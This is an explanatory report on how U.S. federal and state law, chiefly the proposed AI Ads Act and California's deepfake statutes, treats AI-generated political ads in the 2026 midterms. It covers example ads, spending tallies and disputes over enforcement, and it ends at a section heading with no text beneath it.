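# Rules on AI-generated content in election campaigns: California, Utah and Oklahoma in 2026

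## What happened in August 2026, and what prompted it?

Rules on AI-generated content in election campaigns govern when candidates, parties and their supporters may use artificial intelligence to make political ads, and what they must tell voters when they do. The United States has no federal law specifically on this subject. Thirty-one states, including California and Utah, have passed their own laws, but Oklahoma has not. The midterms of November 3, 2026 were the first national elections in which campaigns spent heavily on AI-generated ads. In the months before the vote, politicians and officials from all three states were pressing for or considering new limits.

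In July 2026 one such ad appeared in California's race for governor, promoting the Republican candidate, Steve Hilton. In the ad, an AI-generated Gavin Newsom, the state's Democratic governor, runs a literal "machine" that picks Xavier Becerra as his successor. Becerra, a former health secretary under President Joe Biden, was Hilton's Democratic opponent. Charles Curran, the founder of Menace Studio in Los Angeles, made the video, titled "The People vs The Machine", according to the Washington Examiner's *Spencer Pratt AI ad creator makes ad for Steve Hilton*. *Democrats vs. the AI Ad Machine*, a WSJ Free Expression commentary critical of new restrictions, summarizes the plot as Hilton rescuing California from a contraption that the state's Democratic establishment operates.

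Hilton lost the election, and Becerra was governor-elect by November 20, when Amos (2026) reviewed the campaign for the news site CalMatters in *Artificial intelligence flourished in California election advertising*. The result doesn't show whether the video helped Hilton, since nobody knows how the race would have gone without it. The video matters to the debate because it shows real politicians doing things they never did, which is roughly what people mean by a deepfake. Yet it disclosed its use of AI, and hardly anyone could mistake its shots of the machine for news footage. Anyone drafting a law against deceptive AI ads has to decide whether the law should cover a video like this.

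### July and August 2026

The federal bill came first. On July 27, Sen. Adam Schiff and Rep. Ro Khanna, both California Democrats, reintroduced the AI Ads Act, which would prohibit fraudulent misrepresentation of candidates and political committees through AI-generated content. Both are members of Congress, not the state Legislature, a distinction that headlines about "California lawmakers" can obscure. Schiff had introduced the bill once before, in the 2023–2024 Congress while he was still in the House, according to his office's *Sen. Schiff, Rep. Khanna Reintroduce Landmark Bill* (2026), so the proposal predates the 2026 ads.

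By July there was much more to complain about. *Senate Democrat's new bills would restrict AI-powered ads and paid influencers* (Tani, 2026), published by the news site Semafor, reported that a flood of AI-produced political ads and paid, unlabelled influencer posts had prompted Sen. Adam Schiff to act. Schiff paired the AI Ads Act with a second bill, which would require labels on some posts that political committees pay influencers to make. In a Sacramento Bee opinion article, which his office circulated as *In New Sacramento Bee Op-Ed, Sen. Schiff Calls for New Guardrails*, he cited California's primary elections as a warning about both AI-produced ads and paid influencer posts.

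Each party had found something to object to in those primaries. Much of the anger over paid influencers was directed at Tom Steyer, a billionaire Democrat who spent more than $215 million of his own money on a failed run for governor. His rivals attacked him for paying content creators. Austin (2026) reported on this for the Associated Press on August 7, in *California may fine content creators who don't disclose they were paid*, and noted that other candidates were paying creators too. Only California and Texas had policies requiring creators to disclose such payments, and California was considering fines for creators who didn't. That state proposal dealt with paid posts, while the federal AI Ads Act deals with faked content.

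Critics saw a partisan motive in the federal bill. The commentary in WSJ Free Expression pointed out that its two sponsors are Democrats from a state where AI ads had boosted two unlikely Republican challengers, Hilton and the Los Angeles mayoral candidate Spencer Pratt. Schiff wrote the earlier version of the bill before either man's videos existed, which counts against a partisan motive but doesn't fully answer the complaint about timing. The figures below show why a restriction would affect Republicans more.

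On August 14 the Mercury News, a San Jose daily, reported that AI-generated content was flooding political campaigns and that California lawmakers were trying to regulate it. The summary in the California Courts Newsroom's *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026) calls Hilton's video "disclosed" but does not make clear whether the federal proposal would cover it.

On August 18, the Oklahoma public radio station KGOU reported that the state's Ethics Commission was weighing its first rules on AI in campaign material. The next day, a Utah committee held a hearing on the same subject. Utah already regulates AI in election ads, but a state senator also wanted to ban some deepfakes before elections, starting in 2027. Within the same week, news coverage also discussed a bill before Congress that would apply nationwide.

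### The terms

A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered by AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Many statutes use a broader term, synthetic media, which covers images, audio or video that AI has generated or substantially altered, whether or not they are deceptive. An AI-drawn sunrise behind a candidate's name is synthetic media but not a deepfake. The depiction of Newsom in the Hilton video is clearly synthetic media, but whether it is also a deepfake depends on how strictly one reads the word "seems".

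The laws also differ in what they require. Disclosure rules allow AI-made ads that carry a label disclosing the use of AI. Prohibitions ban certain deepfakes, even labelled ones. Most state laws are disclosure rules. According to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, most of these apply only to ads that depict a candidate doing or saying something they did not do or say.

Many of these laws also apply only during a pre-election window, a set number of days before an election. FiftyPlusOne gives 60 or 90 days as common lengths. For the election of November 3, 2026, a 120-day window opened on July 6, a 90-day window on August 5, a 60-day window on September 4 and a 30-day window on October 4. A video released in late July would have fallen only within the 120-day window on the day it came out. If the campaign kept running it into the autumn, whether a rule with a shorter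 window covered it would depend on whether the statute applies to publishing an ad or to distributing it.

The researcher Scott Brennen, interviewed by Jackson (2026) for NPR, recommended that legislators write rules without regard to the technology. If the worry is fake and deceptive content, he argued, it should make no difference whether the fake was made with AI, Photoshop or an actor. Supporters of AI-specific rules reply that AI has changed the scale and quality of the problem. *AI has invaded the L.A. mayor's race* (2026) quotes people who warned that many viewers will find it harder to tell AI video from real video as the technology improves. Mark Jablonowski, who runs the progressive advertising firm DSPolitical, complained there that once platforms amplify such content, the public is left to work out what is real. Both positions can be right, since Brennen's point is about what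 a law should forbid, while Jablonowski's is a reason for legislators to act now even though they left doctored photographs alone for decades.

### Parody, impersonation and fabricated footage

The ads that shaped the debate vary widely in how likely they are to fool people. The three recurring types are obvious parody, realistic impersonation and fabricated footage.

An obvious parody shows a scene too unrealistic to be mistaken for a record of events. The best-known examples are the "Batman" videos about Pratt, a former reality-television star who ran for mayor of Los Angeles. In the most famous one, Pratt, as Batman, saves the city from Mayor Karen Bass, who is dressed as the Joker. The filmmaker Curran made the videos without Pratt's campaign, and Pratt shared them, according to *AI has invaded the L.A. mayor's race*, which described them as the start of an era of fan-generated AI in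 campaign advertising. By July, Curran was making videos for Hilton.

This history raises the practical question of who should have to label a video, which has little to do with deception. If only candidates and committees must do so, the law doesn't cover a fan who makes a video unasked and posts it unpaid, and it might or might not cover a candidate who shares it. Extending the duty to everyone who distributes the video would cover the campaign, but also every supporter who shares it.

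Hilton's side also used humor. Amos recalled an AI-generated ad that showed Hilton as a gladiator, wowing a crowded coliseum that included Becerra and Newsom. Another, posted on Hilton's X account, showed Becerra lying on a bed in a red robe, looking at a phone and eating from a box of cereal called "Fraudy Loops". The joke plainly includes an accusation of fraud. Viewers can know that the picture is invented and still take the accusation seriously, so calling an ad a parody answers only some of the objections a critic might raise.

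Texas had examples of nearly every kind of AI-generated campaign content, most of them aimed at James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate. PolitiFact described a parody in which an AI-generated Talarico wore a dress and sang a rewritten version of "My Favorite Things". Another clip remade the "daisy girl" ad from Lyndon Johnson's 1964 campaign, replacing nuclear war with gender-reassignment surgery.

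The realistic impersonations of Talarico are different because they show a convincing AI double of him talking to the camera in an ordinary setting. The National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, released a video in which Talarico appears to stand beaming in front of a Texas flag and calls radicalised white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat. A voice whispers "white men", and the double adds, "So true." Talarico never filmed the video. The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* reports that the lines came from social media posts he had written years earlier and that the words "AI-generated" appeared in the video.

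An ad from Ken Paxton, Talarico's Republican opponent, also used real remarks by Talarico, about biological sex, God and Christianity, but went further in altering them. It combined and repackaged the remarks, changed some of the wording and sometimes dropped the context, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, considered this a needless risk and told Axios that Paxton would probably have done better to present the quotations unaltered.

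The two Texas ads are hard to judge. An actor reading a politician's own written words over a photograph would be ordinary negative advertising. The synthetic double adds a tone of voice, a smile and a murmur of self-approval, a performance the politician never gave. Once the script departs from the original wording, as in Paxton's ad, viewers cannot tell which sentences are the candidate's own. Both ads meet the definition of a deepfake, since each shows a man seeming to say on camera what he did not say on camera. Whether both deceive voters about anything that matters is a separate question, and an "AI-generated" label does not settle it because the label does not show which words are real.

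Fabricated footage presents an invented event as though a camera had recorded it. The most often cited example comes from Georgia. In November 2025, Rep. Mike Collins, a Republican seeking his party's Senate nomination, released an AI-generated video of Sen. Jon Ossoff, the Democrat who held the seat, saying things Ossoff never said. The fake Ossoff says he voted to keep the federal government shut down and brushes aside the effect on farmers, remarking that he has only ever seen a farm on Instagram. Senators do record short videos about their votes, and nothing in the scene is fantastical, so viewers get no cue, such as a Joker costume, that the video is fake.

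Fabricated ads can also be still images of little-known candidates. In a school board race in a San Diego suburb, a mailer showed a male candidate behind a desk and his female opponent running a bake sale that never took place. She called the image sexist. Amos included it among the ads that seemed realistic. It may show what local voters will encounter better than any ad from a Senate race, because small contests have few reporters to check a picture and the candidates have little money to respond.

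Democrats have used the technique too. Andrew Cuomo, the former Democratic governor of New York, ran for New York City mayor as an independent in the autumn of 2025 after losing the Democratic primary to Zohran Mamdani. His campaign posted a video entitled "Criminals for Zohran Mamdani", in which AI-generated lawbreakers endorse Mamdani, and soon took it down. FiftyPlusOne was still recalling criticism of Cuomo's AI ads about Mamdani in 2026. The video mixes the categories because its criminals are invented types, as in a cartoon, but they praise a real candidate.

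Campaigns dispute these classifications while the ads are running. In New York, Democrats asked election officials to investigate an AI ad from a Republican campaign for governor, saying it lacked the label the state requires on "materially deceptive" content. The Republican responded that the ad was satire, Axios reported. Many states apply looser restrictions to clearly satirical content, so a campaign that can show its ad is satire may not have to label it. This gives campaigns accused of deception a reason to claim satire.

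### Why the ads multiplied

Campaigns had been slow to use generative AI. PolitiFact cited a November 2025 study that found political actors were wary of it because they expected the press and the public to react badly. That reluctance was fading by the 2026 campaign. Isabel Linzer, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, partly attributed this to President Donald Trump, whose administration routinely uses AI imagery in its communication. She called this a "really normalizing force". Ramesh Srinivasan, a professor of information studies at UCLA whom Amos interviewed, also pointed to how much AI-generated content the president had put out.

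In a Marist University survey of March 2 to 4, 2026, reported by FiftyPlusOne, 85 percent of Americans thought that AI-generated political content would spread misinformation about the midterms. This fear explains why a legislator of either party might see the issue as a popular cause, but the survey was taken before most of the ads existed and is not evidence that they misled anyone.

### How many ads there were

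The most careful public count comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a group at Wesleyan University in Connecticut that tracks political advertising. By September 4, 2026, it had found at least 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI, with just under $80 million spent on them (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). Its first report, in May, had listed 33 ads and about $20 million in spending.

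The researchers found the ads by following news reports about AI-generated ads, searching for ads that carried an AI disclaimer, and having their own coders watch for AI visuals and deepfakes in the advertising they already monitor. The team confirmed what the coders flagged. They also used reports from AdImpact, a company that tracks ad spending, including its estimates of how much was spent on each ad. The list covers broadcast television, streaming television and digital outlets.

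Republican candidates and pro-Republican groups sponsored 80 percent of the ads and accounted for 83 percent of the spending. Pro-Democratic sponsors accounted for 11 percent of the ads and 14 percent of the spending, and issue groups and independent candidates made up most of the rest. Republicans were also outspending Democrats in Senate races that autumn, but by a much smaller ratio. In the two weeks to October 11, pro-Republican spending was $267 million and pro-Democratic spending $196 million, a split of about 58 to 42 percent, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). The Republican advantage in money therefore does not fully explain the party's greater use of AI, and a strict new rule would restrict Republicans more even if it was written without regard to party.

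Sixty-nine percent of the ads had no disclaimer about AI, and these accounted for 78 percent of the spending. Spending averaged roughly $550,000 per unlabelled ad and $345,000 per labelled ad. The true share without a label is, if anything, higher, because one of the project's methods was to search for the disclaimers themselves, which made labelled ads far easier to find.

Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, correctly reported for the Associated Press in late September that state laws had not stopped the lack of disclosure. Some of the 113 or so unlabelled ads may well have broken a state law, but the count does not show how many. No federal law requires a label, some states have no rule, and many state rules cover only deceptive depictions of candidates, so an ad with an AI-generated background can go unlabelled almost anywhere. September 4 was the sixtieth day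 before the election, so in a state with a 60-day window, the general-election ads on the list had run almost entirely before any duty to label them began, though the primaries had windows of their own.

The project calls its total an undercount, because for many ads nobody outside the campaign can be certain whether AI was used. "Made or enhanced" covers everything from full deepfakes to touched-up images, and the published totals do not separate them, so 164 is not a count of deepfakes. The growth since May reflects both new ads and better searching for old ones. Spending estimates also miss content that spreads for free, which is how the Pratt videos became famous. The list does not record how many people saw an ad, believed it or changed their vote.

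The totals kept rising until the election. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that the project's October tally was 220 ads. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that more than 70 percent of the videos had no disclosure. After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gave a higher spending total of $187 million.

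| Date of tally | AI ads found | Spending | No AI disclosure | Republican share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | about $20 million | not given | not given | Wesleyan Media Project |
| September 4 | at least 164 | just under $80 million | 69% of ads | 80% of ads | Wesleyan Media Project |
| Mid-October | 220 | at least $137 million | more than 70% of videos | about 80% of ads | Greenwood, Rogelberg, Amos |
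| November 12 | not given | $187 million | not given | 90% of ads | Deck |

These sums are modest compared with total spending on political advertising. The $137 million spent on AI ads across all races by mid-October is less than a third of what both sides together spent on Senate races alone in the two weeks to October 11.

The November figure needs more caution than the others. Deck took it from Poynter, a journalism institute, without saying who did the counting, and said it was more than 3,000 times the spending of the 2024 cycle. That multiple implies a 2024 total of about $62,000 at most, so small that almost any later sum would look enormous beside it. The Republican share is also hard to reconcile with the October tally. Even if every ad added after mid-October had been Republican, the list would have had to double in under a month to raise the share from 80 to 90 percent of ads.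 The 90 percent may be a share of spending, or may come from a different list. The Wesleyan Media Project's running list of releases, *2026 Elections* (2026), ends at October 30 and has no post-election AI tally for comparison.

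## What would the federal AI Ads Act change?

The closest thing to a federal rule on AI in political ads is an older ban on impersonation. Since 1976, the Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971 (FECA), which governs money in federal campaigns, has banned the fraudulent misrepresentation of campaign authority, meaning that one campaign may not pose as another. The AI Ads Act would widen this ban considerably, but it would not change the phrase about speaking "for or on behalf of" a candidate, and most of the argument over deepfakes is about that phrase.

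### The ban as it stands

The ban has two parts. The first applies only to federal candidates and their employees and agents. The U.S. Code's *Fraudulent misrepresentation of campaign authority* (2021) bars them from fraudulently presenting themselves, or a committee they control, as speaking, writing or acting "for or on behalf of" a rival candidate or a party on a matter "damaging" to that candidate or party.

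A Senate candidate's staff would clearly violate the ban if they sent a letter on the opponent's letterhead announcing a plan to cut Social Security. This part of the ban would not apply if a super PAC (an independent group that can raise and spend without limit) sent the letter on its own initiative, because a super PAC is neither a candidate nor a candidate's agent. It also would not apply if the forged letter only wished voters a happy Thanksgiving, because that damages nobody. If the staff made the same false claim about Social Security in their own candidate's name, they would be lying about the opponent without pretending to be the opponent, and the ban does not cover campaign lies in general.

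The other part, which Congress added in 2002, covers fundraising. It bars anyone from fraudulently claiming to speak for a candidate or party in order to solicit contributions or donations, even if the claim does no damage. So a swindler who poses as a senator's campaign and asks for money in the senator's cloned voice already breaks federal law.

The section does not define what it means to speak for another candidate. On a narrow reading, offenders must pass themselves off as the other campaign or as someone working for it. On a broad reading, making a convincing fake of an opponent talking is enough, even if the ad runs openly under the maker's own name. The two readings usually lead to the same result for forged letters but often differ for deepfakes.

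### What the FEC decided in 2024

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces FECA in civil cases. The parties share its six seats evenly, and the commission needs four votes to act. In July 2023 Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy group, asked it to adopt the broad reading for AI. Under the rule the group wanted, a candidate would break the law by using a deepfake that "purports to show an opponent saying or doing something they did not do", as the law firm Nielsen Merksamer reported. The request would have exempted ads with a clear AI disclosure, according to the FEC's *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024).

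The commissioners had already split over whether FECA gave them any power to regulate a candidate's deepfakes. They still agreed unanimously to invite public comment, and received more than 2,000 comments. On September 19, 2024, they voted not to start writing a rule and said they would keep applying the statute to particular technologies case by case, according to the FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024). In *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*, the AAPC, the trade association for political consultants, reported the vote as 3 to 1 with two abstentions.

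The commissioners then voted 5 to 1 to approve an interpretive rule, a statement of how they read the existing law. *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (FEC, 2024) calls the ban "technology neutral". Under the rule, the legal test is whether someone "fraudulently holds himself or herself out" as acting for another candidate or party, using AI-assisted media, forged signatures, altered documents or any other means.

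That wording favors the narrow reading, because it concerns whom the ad's maker claims to represent rather than what the ad shows. But the commissioners did not apply it to a deepfake of an opponent, the case Public Citizen had raised. They also noted that the interpretation does not bind the public or the FEC, so a later commission could drop it.

Two Democratic commissioners welcomed the interpretive rule as "an important and bipartisan step" (*Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule*). The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, liked its focus on prohibited conduct rather than tools. When the draft appeared, Public Citizen's co-president, Robert Weissman, had complained that the FEC was about to "punt on a simple request" (*FEC’s Spineless ‘Compromise’ Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*). Weissman was right that the FEC had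 avoided his group's question, since it had established only that using AI is no defense for someone who commits the fraud.

### The three changes in the bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Ads Act* (2026), which Sen. Adam Schiff and Rep. Ro Khanna announced on July 27, 2026, would change the ban in three ways. It would extend the ban to content made wholly or partly by AI, extend it to anyone purporting to act for a candidate or committee, and remove the requirement that the matter be "damaging". Schiff's office listed the same three changes when the bill was announced.

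| | Current law | Under the AI Ads Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must obey the general ban | Federal candidates, their employees and agents | Any person |
| Who must obey the fundraising ban | Any person | Any person |
| Whom they may not pose as acting for | A candidate or party, or its employees or agents | Also any other political committee or organization, "real or fictitious" |
| Must the matter be damaging? | Yes, except in fundraising | No |
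| Does the use of AI matter? | No, on the FEC's reading | No, but the statute would name AI as one possible means |
| Must the offender claim to act for someone else? | Yes | Yes |

The AI clause would change the least. It would add the words "including through the use of content generated in whole or in part" with AI to a ban that the FEC already interprets as covering every technology. Its practical value is that commissioners could not undo it, as they could their own interpretation. The bill uses the phrase "artificial intelligence (generative AI)" without defining either term, so it is unclear whether the clause covers only generative AI. This matters little, because the ban would also apply to fraud committed without AI.

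Extending the ban to everyone is a much bigger change. Craig Holman, a Public Citizen lobbyist who helped write the 2024 version of the bill, told PBS he worried that the law didn't cover parties, outside groups and super PACs. For example, a super PAC might place robocalls in a cloned voice that claim to come from a senator's own campaign and tell supporters the senator has quit the race. If the super PAC is independent of any candidate and doesn't ask for money, the current ban doesn't apply to it, but the bill's ban would. The same goes for someone who claims to speak for a committee that doesn't exist, such as an invented farmers' group.

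Removing "damaging" would matter most for fakes that don't obviously harm the person they imitate. If the super PAC's cloned senator instead endorses a House candidate whom the real senator has never backed, lawyers could dispute whether the call harmed the senator. The bill would make that question irrelevant. Together with the extension to everyone, this change would also make the separate fundraising ban almost redundant, since soliciting money under a false identity would already violate the general ban.

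These two larger changes would apply whether or not AI was used, so they would also cover a forged letter or a human impressionist on the phone. Despite its title, the AI Ads Act is mainly a bill against political impersonation by any means, which is close to the technology-neutral approach that researcher Scott Brennen recommended to legislators.

Schiff's office also said that the bill would codify bipartisan FEC recommendations. On December 12, 2024, the FEC unanimously approved 17 proposals to Congress, which *Commission transmits 2024 legislative recommendations* (Garr, 2024) lists by title. One is to "expand the fraudulent misrepresentation of campaign authority prohibition". It is among ten priority items, below four that the FEC considered most urgent. None of the titles mentions AI. In 2022, the year before Public Citizen filed its petition, the FEC had also asked Congress to revise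 the same ban. The office's claim therefore fits the two changes that widen the ban. The AI clause is closer to the FEC's interpretive rule of September 2024, which interpreted current law and did not ask Congress to change it.

The bill has no labeling requirement, no pre-election window and no exemption for parody. It also doesn't define a deepfake, so some of its supporters' descriptions are too broad. Khanna said it would ban AI content that "deceives the public about candidates or elections". Abigail Bellows of Common Cause, a good-government group, said it would ban AI ads that "misrepresent candidates". The text forbids people to misrepresent *themselves* as speaking for a candidate, and an ad can badly misrepresent a candidate without doing that.

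### Two ads and the text

Sen. Adam Schiff wrote in a Sacramento Bee article, which his office republished, that the AI videos Steve Hilton and Spencer Pratt posted in California this year would remain legal because they do not purport to come from the opponents' campaigns or to be actual footage of them. He gave Rep. Mike Collins's fake video of Sen. Jon Ossoff as an example of ads that come very close to the line or cross it.

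He is right about the California videos, but he omitted the simplest reason, which is that the FEC has jurisdiction only over campaigns for the House, the Senate, the presidency and the vice presidency (FEC, 2024). Hilton was running for governor and Pratt for mayor, and the bill does not extend the FEC's jurisdiction to state and city races.

The reasons Schiff did give matter more for federal races, where someone could easily make a similar video. His first reason follows the statute's test of whether the maker poses as someone else's campaign. His second, about whether a video looks like real footage, has no basis in the current ban or the bill. Realism could help show that a maker meant to deceive, but it isn't a separate test. It is also the main difference between the Collins video and the ones Schiff considers legal.

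The Collins video could be treated as a violation, first because it opens with the words "Hi. It's Sen. Jon Ossoff." Collins's campaign wrote the script, cloned the voice and animated Ossoff's official Senate portrait. Columnist Patricia Murphy recounts in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Jon Ossoff warned about deepfakes. Now he is one* (2025) that she learned of the video when a friend called in disbelief at what Ossoff was saying. The video carried a small AI disclaimer, but to see it on a phone, viewers had to open the video full-screen and then tap again to clear the caption covering it. Someone who came across a copy of the clip on its own could reasonably think that Ossoff had recorded it.

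Collins's campaign, however, never hid its role. It posted the clip on its own account, and a post from "Mike Collins War Room" attacked Ossoff for deferring to Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, according to *Rep. Collins unveils AI ad criticizing Sen. Ossoff over government shutdown*. Nobody who read that post would think the account was acting on Ossoff's behalf. The FEC's 2024 test is whether the actor claims to act for another candidate, so this is probably the stronger argument, though it is weaker for copies that circulate without the account name.

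Whichever side is right, the bill would hardly affect whether the ad is legal. The ad already meets every condition that the bill would relax, because Collins was a federal candidate, Ossoff was another candidate, and the invented remarks were plainly damaging. It is therefore illegal now if it counts as speaking "for" Ossoff, and the AI Ads Act would not change that decisive phrase. By naming AI content in the statute and describing ads like this one as their target, the sponsors might persuade the FEC and the courts to choose the broad reading. But they could have settled the point by putting Public Citizen's language about false depictions of an opponent into the bill.

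The National Republican Senatorial Committee's deepfake of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee in Texas, better illustrates what the bill would change. The general ban doesn't currently apply to the committee unless it acted as a candidate's agent, because it is a party body and not a candidate. The bill would extend the ban to the committee. The FEC would then face the same question about speaking "for" someone, but it would be harder to answer because the committee labeled the video and took its lines from Talarico's own posts.

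### The objections

Critics quoted by WSJ Free Expression focused on how far the bill might reach. Jake Morabito, senior director of policy at the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an association of mostly conservative state legislators, warned that "virtually all" campaign communications made with digital tools could in theory fall under it. That overstates the reach of the AI clause alone. A candidate who uses AI to draw a sunrise or tidy up a speech isn't posing as anyone else, and the word "including" makes AI one means of committing the fraud, not an offense in itself. Morabito has a better case on who could face a complaint. The general ban now covers a few thousand candidates and their staff. The bill would extend it to everyone who posts about a federal race, including fans like Charles Curran, who made the Batman videos of Pratt without the campaign's involvement.

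Alex Sharpe, a cybersecurity and AI expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national-security think tank, objected to dropping "damaging", calling it "a limiting principle that helped keep the statute tied to fraud". Supporters can point out that the word "fraudulently" would stay, and that the fundraising ban has done without a damage requirement since 2002. But the fundraising comparison only partly supports them, because fundraising fraud already harms a donor, who loses money. Outside fundraising, "damaging" is the only word in the ban that requires the fraud to harm anyone. Without it, the forged Thanksgiving greeting could be an offense.

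John Coleman, a lawyer who works on AI legislation at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, argued that if the bill bans satire in which AI actors impersonate candidates, or altered videos like Pratt's, it risks restricting political speech at the core of the First Amendment. The bill's backers reply that it covers fraudulent misrepresentation, not satire. Schiff wrote that proving fraud is "a high bar, and it should be", and that nothing in the bill changes the place of parody in campaigns.

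The answer to Coleman's concern about satire depends on how the ban is read. On the narrow reading satire is safe, because a comedian who impersonates a senator under the comedian's own name is not posing as the senator's campaign. But the Collins video, Schiff's example of an ad the bill should stop, would then probably be legal too. On the broad reading the bill could cover the Collins video, but only the word "fraudulently" would protect AI satire. That word would be enough to protect the depiction of Pratt as Batman. It would offer less certain protection to a realistic ad whose sponsor says it was joking, as a Republican campaign for governor of New York said of an ad that Democrats called deceptive. A written exemption for parody would answer part of Coleman's concern.

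### Who would enforce it

The bill leaves enforcement to the FEC and the Justice Department. The FEC has exclusive power over civil enforcement of FECA (FEC, *Legislative Recommendations*, 2005) and must find "reason to believe" that someone broke the law before it may investigate. The Justice Department can bring criminal charges for willful violations. The Campaign Legal Center (2024), a watchdog group that supports the AI Ads Act, referred a political committee to the department, accusing it of filing false reports. The bill gives an impersonated candidate no new right to sue the ad's maker and no quick way to have an ad taken down.

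Civil enforcement was unavailable during the 2026 campaign because the FEC lacked the four members it needs to make any significant decision. It has had fewer than four since May 1, 2025, and could not investigate suspected violations, issue fines or write rules, according to NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026). Complainants can sue the FEC for delay, but this did little to help. When Senate Majority PAC, a Democratic super PAC, sued, the agency's lawyers told the court in April that it had no quorum (the FEC's *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026)). Schiff said in July that time was "of the essence" with the November elections approaching. Even if Congress had passed the bill that week, the FEC would have needed new members to enforce it before the vote.

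The FEC was close to a quorum by early December. President Donald Trump had nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in February, and the Senate Rules Committee approved both on party lines on December 1 (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). The full Senate expected to vote on the evening of December 7. If confirmed, they would join the two remaining commissioners, Lindenbaum and Broussard, both Democrats who had praised the interpretive rule.

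With four members, the FEC would have just enough votes to approve an enforcement action, so any one member could block a case. The commission has already split once over deepfakes. It would also start with more than 300 unresolved enforcement matters. Greenwood (2026) reports in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* that roughly a third of these are nearing the five-year limit for civil penalties. Under that limit, the FEC could seek a penalty over the Collins video until November 2030, but a fine imposed years later would not help voters who saw the ad before an election.

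### Where the bill stood in December 2026

Schiff was the only sponsor of the U.S. Senate's *AI Ads Act* (2026), S. 5135, at introduction, according to the bill's official record. The record lists one action, a referral to the Committee on Rules and Administration on July 27. Khanna introduced the companion bill, the U.S. House's *AI Ads Act* (2026), H.R. 9985, on July 30. It had no cosponsors a month later, according to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk. There is no sign that either chamber held a hearing or a vote on its bill by early December.

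The 2024 version had more visible bipartisan support. Schiff introduced it with Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, on September 17, two days before the FEC declined to write a rule. Congress Docket's *AI Ads Act* (2024) shows no action on the bill after its referral to the House Administration Committee.

Schiff's other bill, the Promoting Authenticity with Influencer Disclaimers (PAID) Act, covers paid influencer posts. He introduced it with Rep. Mark Takano, another California Democrat. According to Tani, the disclaimers would have to be clear and prominent, and video or audio posts would have to state in the content itself whether a political committee paid for them. The requirement would apply to paid posts whether or not they use AI, and would not cover a deepfake that a fan posts for free.

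If the AI Ads Act does not become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will expire and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will control the Senate in the new Congress and will be able to schedule hearings on the bill, but it would ordinarily still need 60 votes there to overcome a filibuster. It would also have to pass the House and be signed by President Trump.

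## What do California's own laws require?

Steve Hilton and Spencer Pratt were not running for federal office, so only state law could set requirements for the AI videos that promoted them. California first restricted deepfakes of candidates in 2019. On September 17, 2024, Gov. Gavin Newsom signed three more bills, AB 2839, AB 2655 and AB 2355. A federal court struck down the first two. In September 2026, the state replaced AB 2839 with a rewritten ban, AB 502, and extended the 2019 law, which was about to expire.

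| Law | Who must obey | When it applies | Who can enforce it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 law (AB 730) | Anyone | 60 days before an election | The candidate shown | In force until 2031 |
| AB 2839 (2024) | Anyone | 120 days before; for some content, also 60 days after | Candidates, committees, elections officials, anyone who received the content | Struck down, then rewritten |
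| AB 502 (2026) | Anyone | 30 days before; for some content, also 38 days after | The person shown, candidates and committees in the election, elections officials | In force |
| AB 2655 (2024) | Large online platforms | 120 days before; some duties for longer | Candidates, officials, government lawyers | Struck down |
| AB 2355 (2024) | Political committees | All year | The Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), the state's campaign watchdog | In force |

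### The 2019 law

Assemblymember Marc Berman, a Democrat, wrote the 2019 law, whose current text appears in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 686* (2026). It bars anyone from distributing materially deceptive audio or images of a candidate within 60 days of an election with "actual malice", which means knowing that the material is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. The ban applies only if the distributor also intends to injure the candidate's reputation or to deceive someone into voting for or against the candidate.

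Material counts as deceptive if a reasonable person would think it authentic and would get a fundamentally different impression from it than from the "unaltered, original version". That comparison works for doctored footage, such as a speech slowed down to make the speaker sound drunk. It is harder to apply to a video generated entirely by AI, which has no original. A candidate could still sue over such a video, but the defendant could argue that there is nothing to compare it with. California's later laws remove that argument by covering media that is "created" as well as altered.

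The law is worded as a ban, but it allows deepfakes that carry the label "This video has been manipulated" (or "image" or "audio"). On a video, the label must stay on screen throughout and be at least as large as any other text. Satire and parody need no label. The law also exempts stations that are paid to broadcast a deepfake, and news outlets that make clear the material isn't accurate.

Only the candidate whose voice or likeness appears can sue, for damages or for a court order stopping distribution. The candidate needs "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases. Courts must give the case priority. The law gives no agency the power to fine anyone.

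The legislature extended the law in 2022 to January 1, 2027, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2355* (2024). Berman's AB 686, which Newsom signed on September 19, 2026, extends it again to January 1, 2031. If the law lapses then, a simpler rule replaces it. That rule requires a disclaimer on campaign pictures into which someone has superimposed a candidate or another person, but it doesn't cover cloned voices.

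### The ban that failed and its replacement

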